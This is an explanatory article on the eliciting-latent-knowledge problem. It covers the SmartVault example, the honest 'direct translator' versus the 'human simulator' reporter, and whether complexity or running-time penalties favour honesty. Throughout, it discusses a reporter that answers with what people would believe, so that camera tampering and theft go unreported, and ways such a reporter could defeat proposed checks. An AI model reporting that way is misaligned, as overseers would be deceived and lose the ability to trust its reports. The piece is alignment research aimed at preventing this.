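# Eliciting latent knowledge: how complex an honest reporter must be, and what limiting it costs

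## What are the predictor, the reporter and the honest answer?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly on facts that its internal computation reflects but its ordinary output does not show. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches alignment theory. Developers train most modern AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters step by step until its outputs fit the data. The resulting model may predict the world very well by methods that nobody can follow. It could correctly predict, in detail, what people would see during a disaster, even if nothing they saw revealed the disaster.

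### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them. The central part of this system is the predictor, a trained model that uses the camera's observations so far to forecast what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out a possible sequence of actions. People look at forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure uses it to pick, from many action sequences, one whose forecast scores well.

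People judge each plan by its forecast, which can look just as good if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond, as it does if the diamond stays on its pedestal. The search ranks plans by these forecasts, so it can't tell which plans protect the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on them because a capable enough planner might defeat those too, and the owner would be in a permanent arms race with their own security system.

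The predictor's accuracy suggests another remedy. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the lens and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Something in its computation must reflect the screen, or the forecast would have been wrong. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, though Christiano and colleagues offer only informal criteria for the word. If the owner could learn about the tampering from the predictor, they could reject the plan.

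Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem using causal diagrams. They specify that the knowledge is latent for the person who asks, which the 2021 text left implicit. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot read shapes out of a cloud of laser points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the objects around it. Giving people the same raw data therefore does not remove the problem.

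Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truth. An honest answer matches the system's belief, so if the belief is wrong, the honest answer is wrong too. An honest reporter for the SmartVault can therefore be only as reliable as the predictor.

### The reporter and its training data

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output "head", a learned part that branches off after the first stage. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and gives an answer. If the honest answer is no, the owner can discard the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

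To train this head, developers need questions with correct answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore start with easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and a person can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may try to tamper with a sensor, provided the attempt is clumsy enough for a person to notice. The data cannot include correctly labeled cases of successful deception, because the person labeling them would have been deceived.

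Friedl and colleagues show the same restriction in their diagrams as a missing arrow. Their simplest example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the training reward, even though sunshine affects the measurements and the system could guess it well.

So developers can only hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. This hope seems reasonable because the predictor already has an internal model of the scene, and translating that model into words may be the most natural way to get the easy answers right.

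### Two reporters with the same training score

To see how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities based on the values of the variables that point to it. Given the values that someone has observed, inference yields probabilities for all the other variables. Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks are messier, but they see no reason why a sound training method should fail in this simpler case.

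Write *s* for the predictor's state once it has finished its inference, and *q* for a question. Let *A* stand for the way in which a person gets from beliefs about the situation to an answer. The two reporters that matter are then two functions of the same state:

- The **direct translator** is *D*(*q*, *s*) = *A*(*q*, *T*(*s*)). The function *T* maps the predictor's variables onto the person's variables.
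- The **human simulator** is *H*(*q*, *s*) = *A*(*q*, *I*(*O*(*s*))). The function *O* extracts from the state only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast second part. The function *I* then performs the inference that a person would perform after seeing them.

*T* fills in what the person should believe given everything in the predictor's state, while *I* fills in what the person would believe after watching the video.

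Suppose the predictor has one variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, and the variable's value is whatever occupies that position. A person has something more like a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then reports whichever of the person's values covers those coordinates. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video, without using the stored positions.

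Their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" compare as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering with the camera undetectably | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

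People can label the open theft and the undisturbed diamond correctly, and on such cases the two reporters give identical answers. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, so these cases give no basis for choosing between them. If the undetectable theft were added, a person would mistakenly label it "yes", and training would then favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. A human simulator doesn't help the owner, because when a plan fools people watching the camera, it also reports that the diamond is safe.

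*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction between these two reporters to language models that may have features tracking the truth while their outputs fit what an evaluator can currently observe.

### The worst-case standard

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. One plausible case defeats the strategy. The case need not be likely, but it must be logically and physically consistent. The reporter's answer must also be plainly bad, meaning that the diamond is gone, anyone who could see the room would agree that it is gone, and the predictor's forecast depended on its being gone.

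Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard by arguing that a method may work on AI systems of roughly human ability and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. But a strategy that fails the standard might still work on most of the models that anyone ever trains, so a counterexample shows that failure is possible without showing how probable it is. Christiano estimated the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

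Several rounds of the game concern better training data. The builder might ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose someone could attack the camera through any of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer is penalized for a wrong answer. The breaker replies with a stronger imitator that infers as well as it can with human concepts, and so checks for all hundred flaws. This imitator matches the operator's labels but still misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

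The builder can then give people AI assistants that extend their understanding. The breaker objects that this may take too much computation. ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, and gradient descent may learn some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way, and find it very plausible that a model able to explain would take much more computation to train. The human simulator therefore remains a counterexample in a stronger form, which makes the best inferences available in the best model of the world that people could reach with the same amount of computation.

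Friedl and colleagues have since proved more generally that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out strategies that produce honest systems most of the time, and it does not apply to strategies that look inside the model. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new ideas, had already advised entrants that a solution probably needs a training penalty that depends on the model's structure. Developers could, for example, penalise the reporter's complexity.

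### Ontology mismatch

How complex the direct translator must be depends on how much the predictor's variables differ from a person's. In this literature, an ontology is the set of variables that a person or model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's ontology and a person's. The mismatch between the grid of positions and the phrase "inside the SmartVault" is mild, and a simple function can translate between them. The mismatch is larger when the predictor models atoms and the people using it talk about solid objects.

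Christiano and colleagues find such physical examples useful as illustrations but do not expect to see them in practice. They worry more about messier mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither more nor less abstract than human concepts and people have no language for them. They point to large language models as evidence that this could happen. In 2021, researchers could recognise some structures inside these models, but a great deal was unrecognisable to them.

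The function *T* may also not exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a precise condition under which it must. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common, so the observables are statistically independent given its value. One agent can be sure that their variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when each observable alone determines the first agent's variable. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any large region reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated regions are independent.

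The condition is strict because the other agent can use one of the observables itself as the hidden variable. A concept that survives every possible translation must therefore be recoverable from either observable alone. Whether the diamond was stolen does not meet this condition if the two observables are the earlier and later parts of the camera's video, because after undetectable tampering the later part looks the same wherever the diamond is. A particular predictor may still represent the diamond's position in an easily translated form, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also does not limit how much text it takes to write down the translation function, or how many steps it takes to carry it out, and either number could be vast.

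### Description length and running time

A program's complexity can be measured by its description length, which is the number of bits or parameters needed to specify it, or by its running time, which is the number of computing steps it takes.

The search for the diamond shows that a short program can take a long time to run. Going through every position, stopping at the diamond, and checking whether its coordinates lie inside the walls takes only a few lines of code. But if the vault measures ten metres in each direction and the predictor has a variable for every cubic millimetre, the program may have to check a trillion positions. Making the grid ten times finer in each direction would multiply the work by a thousand but barely change the program's length. Conversely, a table of a million unrelated answers is long, but looking one up is quick.

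Predictors also differ in description length and running time. ARC gives the example of simple physical laws, which can describe simulations that need any amount of computation. A predictor can likewise be short to specify and very slow to run, so a penalty on length and a penalty on time will favour different reporters.

Even in the mild case of the grid, the predictor's state contains no entry marked "inside the vault". The reporter has to do the search and the comparison with the walls itself, so it couldn't answer if it were only allowed to read off single stored values. But a reporter with no limits could contain a complete model of the person asking. The question is how much the reporter may add to what the predictor already holds.

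## Why might an honest reporter be more complex than one that imitates people?

Training can favour one reporter over another even when both answer every training question correctly. To do this, developers add a regulariser, which is a penalty on some property of the reporter other than its answers. In the pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues provide, training minimises

loss = error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty,

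where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so the direct translator and the human simulator tie on the questions and training selects whichever has the lower penalty.

### The case for penalising complexity

One candidate is a penalty on description length. Several standard training techniques have roughly this effect. Weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and early stopping ends training before the network can fit very intricate functions. Christiano and colleagues leave the details open because they think the same counterexample works against essentially every version.

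The hope is that the direct translator is simpler because it needs to contain less than the human simulator. The human simulator needs a whole human model of the world, including how people's concepts relate to one another, and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator only needs to define each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. To find the diamond, for example, it has to recognise a diamond among the stored positions, but it doesn't need a person's beliefs about how robbers behave or how often cameras fail.

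The formulas for both reporters contain *A*, the step from beliefs to an answer, so the length of *A* doesn't affect which reporter is simpler. The penalty favours the honest reporter if the translation function *T* takes fewer bits to write down than human inference *I* and the extraction of observations *O* together. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* likewise splits an idealised human answer into two parts. The first is Bayesian inference from the observations, which an honest reporter can skip. The second is a function that interprets the question's words in terms of the human's model.

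Developers could try to make the direct translator simpler relative to the human simulator by training a separate reporter for a narrow class of questions, such as which locations contain diamonds, or even for a single question. A narrow direct translator needs to define only a few concepts, whereas a human simulator needs most of the human model to answer anything well. With one trustworthy narrow reporter, developers could then train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one.

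### How translation can become the longer program

The counterexample depends on how each reporter's length changes as the predictor grows. The human simulator does all its reasoning inside the human model, so its length depends on that model, which stays the same size whatever the predictor. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, so it can get longer as the predictor gets bigger. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper limit to this growth, though Christiano later argued that the predictor's own complexity sets one.

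Their example is a reporter that must report how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, the direct translator must recognise which bodies are people. If the predictor models molecules, the translator must also recognise which molecules make up a body. Modelling atoms adds another layer of definitions, and modelling physical fields adds one more. In every case, the human simulator counts the people in the predicted video. With enough layers, *T* becomes longer than *I* and *O* combined, even for this one question, and a complexity penalty then selects the human simulator.

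Christiano and colleagues say that this example isn't particularly realistic. It also can't grow without limit, because the physical world has only finite complexity. The argument therefore relies on other, less tidy mismatches having the same effect. They find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep learning models, whose inner workings look complicated, but they offer no measurement of it.

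The model size at which trouble starts is also uncertain. One deliberately simplified estimate is that a method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work on a real, messy AI system of up to a trillion. The AI system could be larger because most of its parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world, so the part that needs translating would be much smaller than the whole.

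### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the argument more precise using the Game of Life, a simple artificial world devised by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce many recognisable patterns, including the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

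In the example, the predictor has learned these rules. Its state is a probability distribution over complete, cell-by-cell histories of the grid. The predictor discards any history that conflicts with the observations so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and uses them to forecast what people will observe next.

People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they infer objects from how these numbers change. Their model contains five specific types of object, called A to E, and two catch-all types, "Active" and "Stable", for anything confusing. Type D objects have a size of five and move diagonally, so they correspond to gliders. The model also contains rules of thumb, for example that colliding objects become Active and that an Active region emits a D on 2% of steps.

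Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D in a table, then adds up the probabilities of the histories in the predictor's state in which that pattern is there at that time. The human simulator also goes through the predictor's histories, but it converts each one into the totals that people would see. It works out which objects a person would infer from those totals, and reports the probability the person would give to a D being there.

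The two answers can differ greatly. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up from a week's work with Christiano, describes people who distinguish "still life", which never changes, from "soup", which churns unpredictably. They see totals for squares ten million cells wide, and only once every hundred million steps. An adversary could build self-regulating soup whose totals stay constant. If people had built a protective wall of still life, the adversary could turn part of it into this soup and get through. The direct translator would report soup in the wall, but the human simulator would report still life, because that is what people would conclude from the totals.

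To compare the lengths of the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting totals and checking whether a place contains a given pattern or object both take little code. The comparison then depends on the lengths of the direct translator's table of patterns and the human simulator's model of objects. The table has to list every cell in every pattern, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human model describes how objects behave, and the rule for a diagonally moving object made of a million cells need not be much longer than the rule for one made of five. The human model therefore grows more slowly than the table, and if familiar objects contain enough cells, the table may become the longer of the two.

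A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there are six types of object, each with an *n*-by-*n* pattern of cells, and the table uses one bit per cell, so it takes 6*n*² bits. Suppose also that the human model takes 600 bits regardless of pattern size, and that the short pieces of code can be ignored.

| Width of each pattern, *n* | Direct translator's table | Human model | Shorter reporter |
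|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 bits | 600 bits | Direct translator |
| 10 | 600 bits | 600 bits | Neither |
| 11 | 726 bits | 600 bits | Human simulator |
| 100 | 60,000 bits | 600 bits | Human simulator |

The direct translator becomes the longer program once *n* exceeds 10. The crossing point would be the same if the human model took 60*n* bits instead of a fixed number, growing with the width of a pattern rather than its area.

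The calculation assumes that the table must list every cell. But a large pattern made by repeating a small one has a much shorter description, so large patterns make translation complex only if they are also irregular, or at least have no short description that training could find.

The laws of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, so a table of large, irregular patterns could easily be longer than the laws. Christiano and colleagues consider the worst cases for ELK to be those where identifying human concepts in a predictor takes more complexity than specifying the predictor. A complex enough reporter can construct the structure people are looking for, even if the predictor doesn't contain it.

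### Attempts to keep translation short

A concept may have a shorter description than a full list of its parts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons about quarks. The reporter could contain a few facts about diamonds instead of a list of the quark arrangements that make them up: diamonds are rare, they occur in the Earth's mantle, and they are hard and sparkly. A search would then look for a way of classifying quark arrangements that fits these facts. If a few facts are enough to identify diamonds, people's other beliefs about diamonds can be used to check the result. In the Game of Life, the equivalent would be to describe a D as five live cells that move diagonally and let a search find the pattern.

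But the search might find the human simulator again, because the definition "whatever people would call a diamond after watching the video" also fits what people believe about diamonds. The reporter would have to specify a family of possible definitions that excludes this one and still takes few bits to write down. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether such a family exists.

Another approach, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* attributes to some contest entrants, is to train a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest or fastest way to answer questions, so the series could start with an honest reporter. Developers would then penalise the difference between each reporter and the next instead of each reporter's total complexity. Switching from translation to imitation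 always requires adding a model of a human, so it would incur at least a fixed penalty. If the predictors change slowly enough, each small update to an honest reporter should incur a smaller penalty than that.

The Alignment Research Center objects that predictors might not change slowly in the relevant way. One predictor of the Game of Life could track cells, while another could track gliders as whole objects, and there may be no obvious stages in between. A predictor moving from one method to the other could average their forecasts, giving the new method very little weight at first. An honest reporter would need a complete set of definitions for the new method as soon as it appeared, even at that low weight. It might then be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. That reporter would translate honestly where the predictor used its old method and imitate people where it used the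 new one.

The difference in complexity also matters for proposals that don't penalise complexity. One group of entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives identical answers for two situations that look identical on camera. A bad reporter could get the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations that a person would consider possible. Others wanted to test whether developers could easily convert the reporter into a model that predicts human behaviour. A scrambled human simulator would pass this test, because unscrambling it could be harder than building a new model of people.

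Both tricks make the human simulator longer and slower. They defeat the proposals only if the simulator starts out so much simpler and faster than the direct translator that it remains so after the additions. Much of the case against these proposals therefore depends on the same assumption as the case against a complexity penalty.

### Penalising running time

Developers could penalise or limit the number of computing steps the reporter takes. This seems promising because the human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, while the direct translator might only need to look up the answer.

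Looking up the answer may be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on a great many of them, as in the search for the diamond on a fine grid. Similarly, in the Game of Life, the direct translator has to match every cell in an object's pattern to find it, so the time this takes rises in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that people familiar with larger objects would make correspondingly coarser observations, so the time needed to compare an observation with the human model rises more slowly.

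The analysis compares how long one such check takes with how long another takes. The human simulator also has to repeat its check for every history of objects that a person considers possible, which could be a huge number. But this number depends on the human model, so it would not by itself stop translation from becoming slower for large enough objects.

Running time is nevertheless a harder case for the breaker than description length. If the human simulator always took the same time, it would be faster than the direct translator once the predictor was large enough. But the human simulator in ARC's stronger counterexamples makes the best inferences it can, which can take almost unlimited time. The penalty counts only the reporter's own steps, so the direct translator can use the large amount of inference the predictor has already done without being penalized for it, while the human simulator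 has to start again from the video. A bigger predictor does more inference, so this advantage could grow along with the time translation takes.

Whether it does so in practice depends on the training questions. Suppose the direct translator has to read each of ten trillion variables once, and the human simulator has to try every combination of several yes-or-no facts to find the best explanation for a video. With 20 facts, the human simulator tries about a million combinations and is much faster. It becomes slower only with 44 or more facts, since 44 facts give about 17.6 trillion combinations. Easy training questions would never require that much work, so a penalty on running time would favour imitation.

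Adding hard questions is not enough either, because some are hard for both reporters. In the extreme case of an encrypted message, a human simulator couldn't recover the original text in any reasonable time, but neither could the predictor, so the direct translator would have no answer to translate. To give the direct translator an advantage, a question must depend on something that the predictor has computed and that would take a long time to infer within the human model. Someone must also know the correct answer to label the question. Developers would also have to make sure that translation is an efficient way to save time, since a human simulator might find other shortcuts.

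Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions meets these requirements, and they left the problem for further research. As a practical step, they suggested collecting cases that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They had no general method for producing such cases and would have relied on highly skilled people to devise them.

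They also suggest making imitation harder by checking whether a reporter's answers fit together across many different situations. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Some plans repeatedly access a location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera. The predictor assigns a 49% chance to such a plan tampering with the camera and a 1% chance to it really stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the memory trick thinks tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance. When they see an apparently safe diamond, they consider the two explanations equally likely and have no reason to believe both.

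A human simulator would therefore report tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both. The direct translator would report the true rates and show no such relationship between the two events. Developers could then penalise reporters that show this relationship. To avoid the penalty, the human simulator would have to consider other possible situations before answering, which takes time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the complexity theory result that a weak checker can verify many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other than by questioning one.

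A bad reporter might still be able to pass the check with little computation. It could adjust its answers to cancel the suspicious pattern if it could tell whether the human model overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond looks safe. Running the full predictor many times would reveal this but would be slow. A model only twice as large as the human one might reveal many of the same errors, and if the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human model, running the intermediate model many times would take very little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may give the direct translator a large advantage in computing time.

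A consistency check could also look at why the answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers should be consistent because the predictor contains a matching structure, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for stories that people would find coherent. The Alignment Research Center later returned to the Game of Life to work through a simple example of this idea, identifying gliders by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output.

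A penalty on running time could be useful even if it doesn't make complete honesty the fastest strategy. It might produce a bad reporter that uses direct translation as one of several shortcuts. Developers could then try to learn the translation separately and leave out the other shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force bad reporters into this form.

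### When the predictor already models people

The comparisons so far assume that the human simulator must include its own model of how people reason. But a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a good model of human behaviour. If the reporter can use that model, it only has to specify where to find it and how to apply it. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together.

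If the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people, the original argument for a complexity penalty is weaker, because the human model was supposed to be the main source of the human simulator's complexity. Suppose, in the illustrative calculation, that the reporter could find and use that model with 50 bits of code instead of 600. The direct translator's table would then be the longer program even for patterns only three cells wide, where it takes 54 bits. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* similarly argues that a system must learn an accurate model of the world to make good predictions and a human model to understand people's questions, so imitation needs only a few extra bits to connect the two. It leaves people and cameras out of the grid to keep the example simple, but says that including them would probably make the problem harder.

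Sharing parameters between the reporter and the predictor also affects how accurate the labels must be. If developers need 10,000 examples to train an honest reporter, the labels' error rate must be well below one in 10,000, because a human simulator gains an advantage from every mistake it copies. A more complex honest reporter may need many more examples, and so a lower error rate. Sharing parameters is a natural way to reduce the number of examples needed, but Christiano and colleagues warn against it here because the shared parameters include the predictor's model of people, which could make training favour imitation.

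In his earlier work on honest question answering, Christiano treated this reuse as the main example of the problem, but by 2021 he and his colleagues no longer thought research should focus on it. Even if developers stopped the reporter from using the predictor's model of people, the reporter could still build its own, and for a large enough predictor this could be simpler than honest translation. A method that solves this problem must rely on something other than simplicity, and in most other respects it makes little difference where the human simulator gets its model. The counterexample without reuse also needs fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain, including those that don't need to model people.

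Christiano and colleagues also considered whether a model of people inside the predictor could help the direct translator, for example under a penalty that gives a reporter credit for what it reveals about the particular predictor. They doubt it, because both reporters fully describe how a person answers questions and would get the same credit for that. The direct translator would have to make up the difference in complexity with credit for what it reveals about the rest of the predictor.

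## Does the predictor's complexity limit the reporter's?

Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper limit to how complex an honest reporter could become as predictors grow. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that if there is no limit, ELK would be intractable, meaning it could take more computation to solve than anyone has. This would affect every method, not just complexity penalties, because a training run can only search among reporters up to some maximum size. If the honest reporter can exceed any maximum, developers can't rely on training to find it.

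### The exchange between Demski and Christiano

Demski proposed looking for an argument that the correct translation can't be too complex. If researchers instead found good reason to think it can be, they would have to attempt a narrower problem. He noted that a working solution would usually settle the question, because a method that searches for an honest reporter normally has to run the candidates to test them. A proof that the search finishes in reasonable time therefore almost proves that the reporter it finds also runs in reasonable time, at least on the training questions. But nobody had such a method, and Demski thought looking for a limit on complexity might help produce one.

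Christiano replied that the problem need not be intractable. He agreed that translation can be arbitrarily complex, but he did not think it could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. Training the predictor and the reporter together might therefore not be much harder than training the predictor alone. This puzzled Demski, who had assumed that the reporter's complexity was relative to the predictor's, since the reporter receives the predictor's state as input. He asked what "arbitrarily complex" meant.

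Christiano explained that the reporter might always have, for example, 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. If complexity is measured in parameters, a predictor with a billion parameters would need a reporter with a million, and a predictor with a trillion would need a reporter with a billion. The reporter would grow in proportion to the predictor, with no upper limit on its size.

Demski also asked why any relative limit should hold. Christiano's answer depended on defining knowledge as what the predictor actually uses to get a low loss. On that definition, he saw some hope that

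complexity of the honest reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor in use + *h*,

where *h* depends only on the complexity of the human's model. The "part in use" is the part that plays a role in the predictor's computation of the forecast. He gave no proof, and he said that the definition of knowledge was not precise. He considered this the main way in which ELK itself is poorly defined.

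The 2021 account of ELK gives a fuller version of the same idea. To show that a predictor knows a fact, Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of its computation that reliably correlates with the fact and helps to lower the loss because of that correlation. For example, if a robber's fake screen later rips, a predictor can forecast the empty pedestal behind it only by keeping track of the theft. They use such criteria to recognise clear failures of a training method, and say that the criteria are not necessary conditions for knowledge. These criteria are therefore not enough for the proposed limit, which has to cover every fact that counts as knowledge, including the borderline cases they set aside.

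### Why a relative limit could be enough

ARC compares a solution with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train if they did not need honest answers. Developers may change the model's architecture so that it can answer a question after producing its usual outputs. They may also change the training procedure if it still uses a similar amount of computation. The resulting model must run in a similar time and predict about as well as the benchmark when nobody asks it anything. When someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it clearly "knows" to be worse than another.

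These conditions set no absolute limit on the reporter's size or speed. A billion-parameter reporter would add far too much computation to a million-parameter predictor, but little to a trillion-parameter one. The conditions do exclude methods that would succeed only with unlimited computation, although mathematicians may accept a very slow algorithm as a solution. ARC wants to remove the economic incentive to use a riskier system, and that incentive would remain if honest answers were very expensive.

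Christiano and colleagues ask for only a small amount of extra computation, and ideally for an amount that grows more slowly than the benchmark's. A reporter with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity would easily be small enough, assuming that computation rises in proportion to complexity. Christiano's inequality, however, allows a reporter as complex as the predictor plus the human term, which would roughly double the total. The inequality would therefore rule out the hopeless case that worried Demski, but it wouldn't show that ARC can meet its own target.

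Some cases that seem to require a lot of computation from the reporter can also be manageable when compared with the computation the predictor uses. While processing a single input, a predictor might train a smaller model of its own, for example to simulate the objects in a room more quickly. The reporter might then have to learn a new translation for the smaller model each time. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input. If learning a translation adds only a small proportion to the computation needed to learn a model, the same is true for the smaller model.

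Even if the honest reporter's complexity is limited relative to the predictor's, it can still exceed the human simulator's. Suppose the human simulator needs 100 million parameters whatever the predictor's size, and the honest reporter needs 0.1% of the predictor's parameters. With a trillion-parameter predictor, the honest reporter needs a billion parameters, which is small compared with the predictor but ten times what the human simulator needs, so a penalty on parameters still favours the human simulator.

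### What a copy of the predictor leaves out

One possible argument for the limit is that the reporter could rebuild the predictor from scratch. It would then have everything the predictor has, and would need only a model of people to interpret their questions and word the answers. On this reasoning, the reporter's complexity can't exceed the predictor's plus a fixed amount for the model of people.

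But the rebuilt predictor only produces the state *s*, which the reporter already receives as input. In the formula for the direct translator, *A*(*q*, *T*(*s*)), the human model supplies *A*, but neither model contains *T*, the map from the predictor's variables to human concepts. Similarly, having one encyclopedia in Japanese and another in English does not give someone a dictionary that relates the two languages.

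A more complete inequality has three terms:

complexity of the reporter ≤ complexity of the predictor + complexity of the human model + extra complexity of *T* for someone who already has both models.

The rebuilding argument works only if the last term is small. It could be small if a short rule, such as a few facts that people believe about diamonds, picked out the right *T* from the two models. But the human simulator might fit such a rule too, and nobody has written one that reliably excludes it.

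Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely what the translation functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both make good predictions because their models each correspond to reality in some way. An honest translation would map the predictor's model to reality, and then reality to the human's model. A short rule that found this translation for every predictor would solve ELK in principle, though it might be very slow. So anyone who assumes that the last term is small because such a rule exists is assuming much of what ELK researchers are trying to find.

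A better argument starts from Christiano's condition that the predictor must use the fact. If the forecast depends on whether the diamond is gone, something in the computation must differ between the two cases. The reporter has to find that difference and connect it to the right human concept. Naming one variable out of ten trillion takes about 44 bits, so naming a thousand takes about 44,000 bits. This is negligible compared with the predictor's size if the predictor has separate parameters for each of its ten trillion variables.

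The reporter also needs a way to combine the variables it has found. If the predictor combines them into a single value before making its forecast, the reporter can read that value or copy the step that produces it. But the predictor may never combine them. One part of the forecast could depend on a few signs of tampering and another part on different signs, without any step that computes whether tampering took place. Whether it took place would still affect the loss, but the reporter would have to combine the signs itself. The condition therefore makes a limit on the reporter's complexity plausible, but doesn't ensure that the reporter's additional work is small.

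### When translation must exist

The theorem from Wentworth and Lorell on when one agent's hidden variable must translate into another's addresses the missing map more directly. Both agents' variables must satisfy "mediation", which means that they account for everything the observables *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. The first agent's variable Λ must also satisfy "redundancy":

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

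Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are functions that recover Λ from each observable alone. The two conditions together imply translation because any information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through the other agent's hidden variable. Both observables determine Λ, so the other agent's variable must determine it too.

Real variables usually meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, finds the median result, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who knows the second batch of flips has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about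 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median, compared with one bit for the result of a single fair flip.

The theorem does not limit the translation's length or running time. Wentworth and Lorell also leave agents with the "hard work" of working out which words refer to natural latents, the variables that meet both conditions.

The redundancy condition nevertheless suggests one way to translate. A reporter could run the other agent's model forward from its hidden variable to generate an example of *X*₁, then apply *f*₁ to the result. For the coin, it would take the bias, simulate 1,000 flips and find the median. This method is at most as complex as generating an observation plus computing *f*₁, which belongs to the first agent's model. If the first agent is a person and the other is the predictor, this bound, like Christiano's, is a term for the predictor plus a term for the human.

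But this reporter gets its answer from an observation, much as the human simulator does. It is honest because redundancy ensures that the observation reveals the fact, and an undetectable theft does not satisfy redundancy. The argument therefore supports a relative limit only for facts that people could in principle recover from what they observe, and ELK is difficult because of the other facts.

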